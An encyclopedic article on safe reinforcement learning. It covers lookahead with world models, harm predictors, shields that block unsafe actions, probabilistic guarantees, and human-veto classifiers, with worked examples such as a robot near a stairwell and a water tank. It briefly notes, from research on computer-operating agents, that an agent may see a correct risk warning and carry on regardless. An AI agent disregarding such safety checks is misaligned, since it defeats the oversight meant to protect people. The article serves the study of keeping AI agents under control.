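# Model-based lookahead and learned harm predictors in agent decision-making

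## How an agent can check consequences before it acts

In robotics and machine learning, an agent is a system that chooses a series of actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a delivery robot or a language model that operates a computer. Model-based lookahead is a family of methods for checking an action's probable consequences before the agent carries it out. The agent may use a predictive model of its surroundings, a learned estimate of how harmful the action is, or both. If the action looks dangerous, the system blocks, penalises or revises it.

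Most of these methods come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error with a numerical reward as feedback. This works badly when even one error is unacceptable. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) states that an agent without a model or prior knowledge will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. Lookahead is meant to let the agent learn this from a prediction instead.

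### The decision problem

The standard mathematical description of an agent and its surroundings is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$ (the situations that can arise), a set of actions $A$, a transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ (the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$), and a reward $r(s,a)$ that measures progress on the task. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. A fact left out of the state cannot influence a prediction, so the state must include everything about the past that matters.

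A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. The usual aim is a policy with the highest expected total reward, where "expected" means averaged over the chances in the transitions and in the policy itself. (Textbooks often multiply later rewards by a discount factor so that they count less. Over a few steps one can leave it out.)

Nothing so far separates a late parcel from a broken hip. A designer could put both into the reward, with a large negative number for the hip, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such penalties rarely give guarantees. It recommends constraints, which separate "what we want" from "what must not happen". That calls for a second number, the cost $c(s,a)$, which the designer attaches to undesired events and keeps apart from the reward. The result is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha,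 Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. For a fixed number of steps, *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it in essentially this form:

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t\Big] \le d$$

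Here $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps ahead, and $d$ is the cost budget. If the cost is 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise, and the run ends at the first accident, the expected cost is the probability of an accident. A budget of 0.02 then allows an average of two accidents per hundred runs, so a policy reported to "satisfy the constraint" can still cause accidents. Kushwaha and colleagues also describe a stricter constraint, which keeps the cost below a limit at every step. Learning algorithms have trouble with it, so engineers often enforce it with a separate component that can override the policy.

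A second problem is that the averages depend on probabilities the agent does not know. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates reward and cost under the environment's true dynamics. An agent that plans inside a learned model has to use the model's probabilities instead, and *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) formulates its problem this way. A plan can therefore stay within the cost limit in the model but exceed it in the real environment.

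### Predicting what happens and judging how bad it is

A world model stands in for the transition probabilities when nobody can write them down. The basic recipe, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give it, starts with running some ordinary policy and recording every transition: the state, the action, the reward and the state that came next. The engineer then picks a function $f_\theta$ that takes a state and an action and returns a predicted next state, and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the squared prediction error over the recorded data $D$ as small as possible:

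$$\min_\theta \sum_{(s,\,a,\,s') \in D} \big\lVert f_\theta(s,a) - s' \big\rVert^2$$

After that, the agent can plan with the fitted function. Gammelli and colleagues add that this works for fairly well-behaved systems whose records cover the states and actions well. They also warn about combining a learned model with an optimiser. A search for the best-looking plan tends to land on plans whose predicted performance is high only because the model is wrong about them. (Rare events also contribute little to the sum above, which is one of several reasons why learned models miss them.)

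To look more than one step ahead, the agent first has the model predict a state from the present state and an action. It then gives the model that predicted state with a second action, and so on. The resulting sequence is called an imagined rollout because the agent does not take these actions in the environment. Any error in the first prediction becomes part of the input to the next.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes the main ways of using rollouts from a world model. A planner can use them to compare candidate action sequences when it has to decide. A designer can instead train a policy on imagined experience beforehand. The finished policy may never query the model again, but it keeps any biases the model had. The survey adds that a model can also be used to test policies without issuing any actions.

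A robot with a camera receives only images, not the state of the world. Its world model therefore compresses the history of observations into a latent state, a compact internal description, and predicts from that. In Wang and colleagues' general form, the model predicts reward and cost as well as the next latent state. They point out that the compression has a weakness, because two histories that are equivalent for predicting reward can still differ in a variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one.

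A forecast of the next state does not yet contain a verdict on it. "State prediction is not equivalent to risk prediction", as Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, put it in their work on agents that operate computers. The verdict comes from a harm predictor, a learned function that estimates the cost or the probability of harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give a formula that joins the two parts. Leaving out the reward, it reads:

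$$P(\text{harm} \mid s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\; P_{\text{harm}}(s')$$

An agent can estimate the risk of an action by multiplying the probability of reaching each possible next state, given by the world model, by the probability that the state is harmful, given by the harm predictor, and adding the products. An error in either probability can make a product too low, even if the other probability is right. For example, the world model may correctly forecast that a command will empty a folder, while the harm predictor rates an empty folder as harmless. Or the harm predictor may correctly rate a fall down the stairs as a disaster, while the world model gives falls almost no probability.

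Some harm predictors judge an action without forecasting its consequences. Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier on a human overseer's decisions to block or allow actions. Given the present state and a proposed action, the classifier decides whether to block it. This avoids the need to learn a world model, but the decision comes without any account of what would have gone wrong.

### Acting on a bad forecast

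The bluntest response is to block the action, using a component called a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put one. The shield can come before the agent and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after the agent and replace the chosen action with a safe one only if it would violate the safety specification.

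Penalising an action leaves it available but makes it less attractive. The agent maximises $r - \lambda c$ instead of $r$, where $\lambda$ sets how heavily each unit of cost counts against reward. The designer doesn't have to guess $\lambda$, because a common procedure, which Kushwaha and colleagues derive from the constrained problem, raises it when the policy exceeds its cost limit and lowers it when the policy is below the limit. The penalty can be applied while a policy is learning or while a planner is ranking candidate plans, and Huang and colleagues do both in different versions of their system. Penalising can also be combined with blocking. In the scheme of Saunders and colleagues, the overseer replaces a catastrophic action with a safe one and gives the agent a negative reward for proposing it.

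Revising a risky plan suits agents that can read an explanation of the risk. In Chen and colleagues' system, a language model predicts the consequences of each candidate action, and a rule turns the predicted policy violations into a risk score. If every candidate scores above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation of the risk, revises its plan and proposes another action. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, distinguish this from a weaker arrangement in which the agent sees the forecast but may ignore it.

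All of these responses depend on the predictor raising the alarm at the right moments, and two numbers describe how well it does this. Recall is the share of harmful actions it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. If 10 of 1,000 proposed actions are harmful, and a predictor flags 6 of those 10 and 50 of the 990 harmless ones, its recall is 60% and its false alarm rate is about 5%. Even with a false alarm rate of 5%, 50 of the 56 alarms interrupt harmless work.

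Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for either number. The predictor just described is right in 94.6% of cases, but one that never raises an alarm would be right in 99%. Zhao and colleagues found this problem in real forecasts, where a model can have good accuracy but miss many of the risky cases if most recorded actions are harmless. Lowering the alarm threshold raises recall but causes more false alarms, so how far to lower it depends on how much harm a miss would do.

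### A robot at a stairwell

Suppose a robot must deliver a parcel to a door. It can drive along an open landing beside a stairwell or through a back corridor. Each route takes two steps. Delivery earns a reward of 10, but each step in the corridor subtracts 1.5 for time and battery use, so that route yields 7. A fall down the stairs has a harm score of 1 and ends the run without a delivery. The operator sets a harm limit of 0.02.

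In a case this small, learning the world model means counting outcomes. The robot fell over the edge in 10 of the 2,000 recorded steps along the landing, so the estimated chance of a fall there is 0.005 per step. The corridor has no stairs and no recorded falls.

For the landing, the predicted cost of the first step is 0.005. The robot takes the second step only if the first goes well, so that step adds 0.995 × 0.005, for a total just under 0.01. The chance of arriving is 0.995 × 0.995, or about 0.99, so the expected reward is 9.90. The landing is within budget and its expected reward is almost 3 points higher than the corridor's, so on these numbers the robot is right to take it.

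Now suppose someone mops the landing. The robot's state consists of its position, heading and speed, and every recorded step was on a dry floor. On the wet floor, the true chance of a fall is 0.10 per step.

| Route | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within the budget of 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 7.00 | 0 | yes |
| Landing, as the model predicts it | 9.90 | 0.01 | yes |
| Landing, as it is when wet | 8.10 | 0.19 | no |

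The robot takes the landing because its forecast has not changed. In a hundred such deliveries it would fall about 19 times, but the model predicts one fall. The harm predictor rates the harm of a fall correctly. The error is entirely in the model's predicted probability of a fall, which is multiplied by that rating.

None of the three responses helps. A shield with its threshold at the budget allows the action because the forecast of 0.01 is below 0.02, and no request for revision goes out for the same reason. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 50$, the landing scores 9.40 in the model and the corridor scores 7, although the landing's true score is −1.40. A large enough weight would keep the robot off the landing, but with the dry-floor forecast $\lambda$ would have to be about 290, and the robot would then also go the long way round on every dry day.

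The table also shows why the cost has to be kept separate from the reward. Even with the correct figures for the wet floor, the landing has the higher expected reward, 8.10 against 7, so an agent that considered only reward would still drive past the stairs. With a cost budget, if the policy may choose at random, the best solution under the correct figures is to take the wet landing about one time in ten, because that uses up the budget exactly. If this is unacceptable, the limit has to apply to each action rather than to the average.

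The wet floor example is invented but plausible. Gammelli and colleagues list friction among the things that are hard to model accurately in robotics. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical case with a different cause, in which a robot's internal state loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it.

### Where the designs put their trust

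For any design that checks consequences in advance, we can ask what someone must know beforehand, what the system learns, and what happens when the learned part is wrong.

Classical shields require the most preparation. The shield described by Alshiekh and colleagues needs a formal safety specification and a coarse, conservative model of the environment, but has no learned components. Other shields use a learned model and provide less assurance. Harm predictors trained on human vetoes need no model of the environment, but they do need a person who recognises danger in time, and their reliability depends on how well the classifier handles situations that the person never judged. Planning under a cost limit inside a learned world model requires little more than a cost signal and a budget, but it is vulnerable to the mistake in the stairwell example. Safety filters for camera-guided robots learn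 to recognise danger from images and hand control to a backup policy, such as braking, so they also depend on the backup working.

Bengio and colleagues keep many candidate theories of the world instead of searching for a single correct model, and they judge an action by a cautious theory among those that remain plausible. Their bounds on the probability of harm require that the true theory had some weight from the start, so at least one candidate must allow for the relevant hazard, such as a wet floor. For software agents, the forecast is often a text description of what a command will do, which the system checks against written safety policies. Even when this check produces a correct warning, the agent may carry on regardless.

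## Shields that block unsafe actions, with a given model and with a learned one

To build a shield, a designer needs a rule about what must never happen and a model of what can follow from each action. Alshiekh and colleagues write both by hand, which lets them prove that the agent never breaks the rule, even early in learning, when most of its choices are bad. The model is harder to write than the rule, so later researchers have tried to learn it from data, but this gives a much weaker guarantee.

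### The rule and the rough model

The rule is a safety specification written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events that adds operators such as $\mathbf{G}$ ("always") and $\mathbf{X}$ ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. Any violation of a safety specification happens within a finite number of steps, and nothing that follows can undo it. "The tank never runs dry" is a safety specification, but "the robot eventually arrives" is not, because a robot that hasn't arrived yet may still do so.

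The running example of Alshiekh and colleagues is a hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. The tank holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. With one step per second, the specification is:

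$$
\begin{aligned}
&\mathbf{G}(\text{level} > 0)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{G}(\text{level} < 100)\\
&\wedge\ \mathbf{G}\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{close} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{close})\big)\\
&\wedge\ \mathbf{G}\big((\text{close} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{open})\big)
\end{aligned}
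$$

The top line requires the water level to stay within bounds. The middle line means that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. The bottom line is the same rule for opening. A standard algorithm turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads events one at a time, tracks the relevant history (such as how long ago the valve switched) and enters an error state if a rule is broken.

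The hand-written model is an abstraction that coarsely lists what can happen, without probabilities. For the tank, it contains little more than the flow rates. It leaves out the heater, whose energy use depends on the water level in a way the agent has to learn. The designer needs to model only the part of the world that the rule concerns, which can be far smaller than the part that affects the reward.

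### A game against the environment

An algorithm then combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game between the agent and the environment. On each turn, the environment can produce any observation that the abstraction allows, and the agent responds with an action. The agent loses if the rule is ever broken. Treating the environment as an opponent covers every case the abstraction allows, including the worst one.

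The algorithm solves the game backwards. It starts with the set of all states in which the rule is still intact. It deletes a state if the environment has some move there that leaves the agent with no reply inside the set. Each deletion can doom further states, so the algorithm repeats the pass until nothing changes. The states that remain form the winning region $W$, from which the agent can stay safe forever if it plays well. The safe actions are the ones that keep the game in this region:

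$$\text{allowed}(g,\ell) = \{\, a \;:\; \delta(g,\ell,a) \in W \,\}$$

Here $g$ is the current state of the game, $\ell$ is the latest observation, and $\delta$ gives the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$.

The game for the water tank has 602 states, and most of them are winning. Suppose the tank holds 94 litres and the valve is closed. Opening the valve breaks no rule immediately, but it then has to stay open for three seconds. If nobody draws water in that time, up to 6 litres can flow in and the level could reach 100. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. It also keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve may open again. The algorithm works out both limits from the flow rates and the three-second rule; they are not in the specification.

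A check that covered only the next second would allow the opening at 94 litres, and two seconds later no legal action could prevent the overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before anything looks wrong.

### Before the agent or after it

A preemptive shield is placed before the agent and removes the unsafe actions, so the agent in effect acts in a different Markov decision process. A post-posed shield, placed after the agent, overrides only unsafe choices. It also works with an already trained policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

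When the shield replaces an action the agent proposed, the learning algorithm still needs a reward value for the proposed action. The designer can assign a punishment, so that the agent learns to avoid the action without executing it. Alternatively, the designer can assign whatever reward the substitute action earned. The agent may then keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, which does no harm as long as the shield replaces them. Under either scheme, the shield has to stay on after training, because even the punished agent may still have unsafe actions in its final policy.

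The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions instead of just one. The shield then executes the highest-ranked safe action and substitutes another only if every action on the list is unsafe. This interferes less with the agent's preferences and lets the agent update its estimates for several actions at once.

Ordinary learning algorithms keep their convergence guarantees under shielding because the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process. For complicated rules, this holds only if the agent can observe the shield's internal state. In the tank, for example, whether the valve may close at a given water level can depend on how recently it switched, so the agent needs that information as well as the water level. A post-posed shield must also choose its substitute actions by a fixed rule or with fixed probabilities.

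### What the guarantee covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no sequence of events that the agent, the shield and the environment can jointly produce violates the specification, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. The result does not depend on what the agent has learned. It does depend on the abstraction being conservative: any sequence of observations and actions that can occur in the real environment must also be possible in the abstraction. (The game must also be winnable from the starting state, or there is nothing to enforce.)

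If an abstraction allows more behaviour than the real environment can produce, the shield still prevents harm but restricts the agent more than necessary. For example, if a cautious designer assumed that 5 litres per second could flow in, the shield would forbid opening the valve above 84 litres, and the tank would still never overflow. The shield can fail when the abstraction leaves out something that can really happen. If the true inflow could reach 3 litres per second but the designer wrote 2, the shield would permit opening the valve at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow.

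When an observation contradicts the abstraction, the construction counts the game as won for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that match its model. A shield built exactly this way therefore allows every action from then on. A designer would presumably want an emergency stop instead.

The proof also shows that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and the observations so far, that action would have a non-zero chance of leading to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. No shield built from the abstraction alone could therefore be more permissive and equally safe.

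### What the experiments found

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four kinds of simulation. In two small grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls. One grid also had bombs on which the robot could not stay for more than two consecutive steps, and the other had a moving opponent. The software computed the shield in 2 seconds for the first grid and 0.6 seconds for the second. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. An unshielded robot with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the best reward. In the grid with the opponent, only the robot that ranked three actions and was not punished when the shield overrode it found the optimal path.

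In a driving simulation, a car had to drive around a block without touching the walls. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the water tank, shielded and unshielded agents both reached an optimal policy, but the shielded agents did so much sooner.

The hardest test was *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing without a diver when it still had enough oxygen. The shielded agent committed no violations and scored about the same as it did without a shield. The agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the depth, the oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator.

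The experiments produced no violations, as the theorem predicts for a correct abstraction. A correct abstraction is comparatively easy to write for a simulated world, and in the grid worlds it was exact. The experiments are more informative about how shielding affects performance. In these tasks, it reduced performance only slightly or even improved it. They don't show how hard it would be to write a conservative abstraction of a busy kitchen or a company's computer network.

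### Shields that bound a probability

A classical shield guards against every possible violation, however unlikely. In the stairwell example, a robot on the dry landing falls with probability 0.005 per step. A conservative abstraction has to include that fall, so a classical shield would close the landing permanently. Probabilistic shields, which Nils Jansen and colleagues presented in 2020, instead calculate the probability that each action leads to an unsafe state and block the action if that probability exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 0.02, such a shield would permit the dry landing (0.01) and block the wet one (0.19), provided it had the right figures. But Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, note that these shields still require known transition probabilities. By contrast, the designer of the water tank had to know only that up to 2 litres per second can flow in, not how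 often that happens.

### Learning the model instead

If a simulator is available, a shield can use it to try out actions. Bounded prescience shielding, which Giacobbe and colleagues introduced for Atari games in 2021, searches the possible futures in a copy of the game and steers the agent onto a safe path. In the worst case it has to examine every sequence of actions up to the horizon, which for ten actions and a horizon of five steps means 100,000 sequences per decision. Outside of games, a perfect copy of the environment is rarely available.

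In the same year, Chloe He, Borja G. León and Francesco Belardinelli proposed latent shielding, which replaces the simulator with a learned world model. The shield runs the agent's policy forward on the model's latent states, without rendering images, and checks the predicted future for violations. This takes little enough computation to look 15 steps ahead and to be used during training. In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) still considered latent shielding short-sighted. Prediction errors accumulate over longer rollouts, so they looked for a way to extend the horizon without lengthening the rollouts.

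Their method no longer needs an abstraction. It needs labels: for every state that the agent visits, something has to report facts such as "collision" or "red light", so that the system can tell whether the rule held. From those records the system learns a world model (they used DreamerV3, a general-purpose one from 2023) and everything else that the shield requires. A decision then goes as follows:

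1. The task policy, which has trained only for reward, proposes an action.
2. The world model imagines 512 rollouts from the current latent state. Each begins with the proposed action, continues with actions from the task policy, and lasts 15 steps.
3. A learned cost predictor estimates a cost for every imagined state, with a target of 0 if the rule holds and $C$ if it doesn't. Two learned functions, the safety critics, estimate the cost that would follow after step 15. This extends the horizon to 30 steps.
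4. A rollout counts as safe if its total cost is below $\gamma^{T-1}C$. Later costs count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so this is what one violation at the last step, $T = 30$, would cost.
5. If at least 99% of the rollouts are safe, the agent executes the action. Otherwise a separate safe policy, which has trained only to minimise cost, chooses the action.

The safe policy serves as the backup, but engineers who already have a reliable backup, such as braking in a car, can use that instead. In step 3 the system uses the lower of the two critics' cost estimates, because overestimates would make the shield too cautious. As a result, the shield uses the more optimistic estimate when the critics disagree.

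Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that there is little protection early in training, because none of these parts works yet. A classical shield, by contrast, is complete before the agent takes its first action.

### How many rollouts, and how good a model

The fraction of safe rollouts is an estimate of a probability, and standard statistics describes how far off it can be. Let $\mu$ be the true probability that the agent, having taken the proposed action, breaks no rule for $n$ steps. Let $\tilde\mu$ be the fraction of safe rollouts among $m$ samples. If the samples come from the true environment, Hoeffding's inequality gives

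$$P\big(|\tilde\mu - \mu| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$$

To be within $\epsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is therefore enough to draw

$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

rollouts. With a learned model there is a second source of error, so the proof gives half of $\epsilon$ to sampling and half to the model. Halving the permitted sampling error quadruples the number of rollouts:

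$$m \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For the model's half, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, require the following in every state $s$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_s \,\|\, \hat q_s) \le \frac{\epsilon^2}{2n^2}$$

Here $q_s$ is the true distribution of the state that follows $s$ under the agent's policy, and $\hat q_s$ is the model's estimate of it. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Pinsker's inequality then implies that the model's one-step probability for any event is wrong by at most $\epsilon/(2n)$. Over $n$ steps, these errors add up to at most $\epsilon/2$.

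The shield executes an action only if $\tilde\mu \ge 1-\Delta+\epsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the risk the designer tolerates. If the estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, an approved action has a true violation probability of at most $\Delta$. The Atari experiments used $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.09$, which gives the 99% in step 5. So the stated guarantee is that an approved action leads to a violation at most 10% of the time.

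With these settings and 512 rollouts, the formula for a learned model gives a $\delta$ of about 0.25. A confidence of 95% would take 911 rollouts. (Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic when almost all rollouts are safe, so the estimates are probably better than this suggests.)

The condition on the model is much harder to meet. For a horizon of 30 steps, it implies that no one-step probability is off by more than 0.0015 in any state. On the wet landing, the robot's model was off by 0.095, more than sixty times as much. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption quite strong and say that it may hold only after the agent has sufficiently explored the whole state space. They suggest that accuracy in the states that matter for safety may be enough, but those states are near accidents, and a careful agent seldom visits them. DreamerV3's training reduces a divergence of this kind but doesn't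 certify that it has fallen below the limit. The bound also assumes that the system can tell which rollouts contain a violation, which in practice depends on the learned cost predictor and critics.

### Catastrophes too rare to turn up in a sample

Suppose the model is perfect, and the proposed action leads to catastrophe in 1 rollout out of 1,000. The chance that 500 rollouts contain no catastrophe at all is

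$$0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$$

About three times in five, then, all 512 rollouts are harmless. Even if one goes wrong, a shield with the Atari settings still allows the action, because it requires only 99% of the rollouts to be safe, which permits up to five bad ones. The table assumes that the shield's world model, cost predictor and critics are all perfect.

| True probability of a violation | Chance that 512 rollouts contain none | Chance that the shield overrides the action |
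|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | under 0.002% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 41% |
| 2% | 0.003% | 94% |

This shield is good at catching risks of a few per cent but almost always misses a risk of one in a thousand. It is working as intended, because the designer accepted violations up to 10%. That may be fine in an Atari game, but an agent that runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe at each of 1,000 separate decisions has a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

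The obvious remedy is to lower $\Delta$. With $\Delta = 0.001$ and $\epsilon = 0.0005$, the general formula requires about 30 million rollouts per decision for 95% confidence. A designer who accepts an action only if no rollout contains a violation needs far fewer, about 3,000 from a perfect model. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000 or more, 3,000 rollouts would all be safe less than 5% of the time. A fast computer can therefore handle the sampling problem. But more rollouts don't correct errors in the model, and if the model gives a hazard zero probability, no number of rollouts will reveal it. The model must also be more accurate, because at $\epsilon = 0.0005$ the permitted one-step error over 30 steps falls to less than one in 100,000.

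### Results in Atari games and simulated robots

In 2023 Goodall and Belardinelli trained agents on five Atari games for 10 million steps each. They compared DreamerV3 alone, DreamerV3 with an automatically adjusted penalty for rule violations, and DreamerV3 with their shield. The rules forbade events such as crashing the car in *Enduro* or losing energy in *Kung Fu Master*. The counts below cover all of training.

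| Game | Violations, unprotected | Violations, penalty | Violations, shield | Best score, unprotected | Best score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

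The shield reduced violations in every game, by 97% in *Kung Fu Master* but only 21% in *Enduro*. Two agents that learn without a world model broke the rules less often in *Enduro* than the shielded agent did, and the paper gives no firm explanation for this. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The higher scores also need careful interpretation, because avoiding hits and staying alive is mostly also the way to score in these games.

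The task goal and safety can conflict in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with continuous movement, because the quickest route to a goal may lead through a hazard. The plain version of the shield gave erratic results on these tasks. Goodall and Belardinelli suspect that the task policy keeps heading for the hazard because it has never learned to avoid it, while the safe policy keeps braking, so the robot makes no progress.

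In 2024 they therefore let the task policy learn about costs too. The simplest of their three variants subtracts a multiple of the predicted cost from the reward during training. The second also gives less weight to rewards from actions that look risky by the backup policy's standards. The third strongly discounts rewards from imagined rollouts that break the rule.

Averaged over five training runs, all three variants committed fewer violations than DreamerV3 with the adjustable penalty. In the easiest task they had between 9,354 and 13,937 violations in a million frames, against 24,996 for the penalty method. In a harder version they had about 30,000 against 52,157, and with a car-like robot between 11,423 and 14,500 against 28,639. But they also earned less reward, slightly less in the easiest task (17.3 to 18.2 points against 19.2) and much less in the harder one (9.2 to 10.6 against 15.8),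 where training had apparently not finished. In a longer run of 10 million frames, the simplest variant seemed to become unstable, while the other two remained stable.

A learned shield can cut violations roughly in half compared with a good penalty method, and sometimes by much more. But in the shorter Safety Gym runs, even the best result is close to one violation per hundred frames. Over 10 million frames the rate was lower, but every method still committed at least 17,000 violations, or more than one per 600 frames. Learned shields are therefore useful where having fewer violations is enough, but not for enforcing a rule that must never be broken.

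### RECREG and the return of the backup question

Since these systems appeared a few years ago, researchers have tried other kinds of learned model for shielding. *RECREG* lists shields that use Gaussian processes (a statistical method whose predictions come with uncertainty estimates) and ensembles of neural networks. *RECREG* itself changes what the shield estimates.

Approximate model-based shielding estimates the risk of taking an action and then continuing with the task policy. The water-tank shield is more lenient, allowing any action after which the agent could still stay safe by acting carefully. RECREG uses a probabilistic version of this second test. At step $t$, it allows an action if the chance of ever breaking the rule, given that the backup policy takes over right after the action, is below a limit $\epsilon_t$. A robot may therefore move towards a hazard even if its task policy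 would drive through it, and the shield intervenes only when the backup policy would no longer be safe enough. This gives the agent more freedom but makes safety depend more on the backup policy.

The limits must add up to at most the total risk $\epsilon$ that the designer accepts. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the whole run then violates the rule with probability at most $\epsilon$, if the backup policy is safe enough from every starting state and the shield calculates the risks correctly. This holds because only the backup policy acts after the last step $t$ at which the shield let the task policy act, and the shield checked at that step that the remaining risk was below $\epsilon_t$. The risks of the earlier steps were below their own limits, so all the risks together add up to at most $\epsilon$.

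Splitting a total risk budget of 5% evenly over 100 steps leaves 0.05% per step, which is too small to measure with 500 rollouts and makes the shield overly cautious. Goodall and Belardinelli instead subtract only each step's immediate risk from the budget and carry the rest forward.

How the shield calculates the risks depends on what the designer knows:

- If the transition probabilities are known, the shield computes the risks exactly, and the guarantee holds from the first step of training.
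- If they are unknown, the shield can estimate them by counting how often each action led to each state. It then computes the risks from the counts.
- The shield can also learn the risk of each action directly, without a model. In that case the guarantee is one of convergence in the long run.

All three versions use the same correction for the conflict between the task policy and the shield in Safety Gym. When the shield rejects an action, the task policy records a value of zero for it, so the policy doesn't keep choosing a blocked action because it seems useful for the task.

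In tests on small environments, with ten runs each, RECREG reached the intended safety level in almost every case, but sometimes fell short where there were many states. Goodall and Belardinelli compared the version with known probabilities to ProbShield, a 2025 probabilistic shield that distributes the permitted risk over the possible next states. RECREG earned more reward in all four environments. Each method fell slightly short of its safety target in one environment (RECREG reached 95.1% against a target of 96%, and ProbShield 98.5% against 99%), but both gaps are within the reported error. In *Seaquest*, RECREG combined with DreamerV3 scored higher than approximate model-based shielding and the penalty method, with a low rate of violations. The unprotected agent also seldom broke one of the two rules, because that rule mostly describes good play. The guarantee for this version again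 depends on an accurate world model.

For the version that counts transitions, the theory gives the amount of experience that the guarantee requires. The agent must have tried every action in every state a number of times on the order of

$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\right)^2 |S| \,\ln\frac{|A||S|}{\delta}$$

where $H$ is the horizon within which dangerous actions reveal themselves, $\epsilon'$ is a number smaller than the permitted risk per step, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For 100 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 10, $\epsilon' = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 900 million tries for each pair of a state and an action. It is a worst-case figure, and the experiments got by with far less. But "every action in every state" includes driving off the landing. When even one such try is unacceptable, the knowledge has to come from somewhere else, for example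 from a person who watches the agent and vetoes dangerous actions.

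## Harm predictors trained on human vetoes

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem for an agent that can learn only from its own actions. The agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it cannot tell which is which. If it avoids both, it may miss the high reward, but if it tries one, it may be stuck with low reward permanently.

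### From a human overseer to a classifier

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues trained agents on three Atari games with a human overseer who could veto their actions. They called an action catastrophic if the overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training, which excludes moves that are merely slow or clumsy. Because the definition rests on the overseer's judgement, nobody has to write it as a formula.

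The procedure had three phases:

1. A researcher watched a new agent play for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down, and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one.
2. The researchers paused the game and trained an image classifier, which they called the Blocker, on the recorded decisions. They set its alarm threshold low enough to catch every catastrophe if possible.
3. The Blocker took over from the person, and the game ran at full speed for 12 to 24 hours.

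Atari researchers normally don't mind if an agent dies millions of times, so the team had to pick events to treat as catastrophes.

| Game | Catastrophe | What the Blocker did instead | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | Moved the paddle up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Made the same move without firing | No catastrophes |
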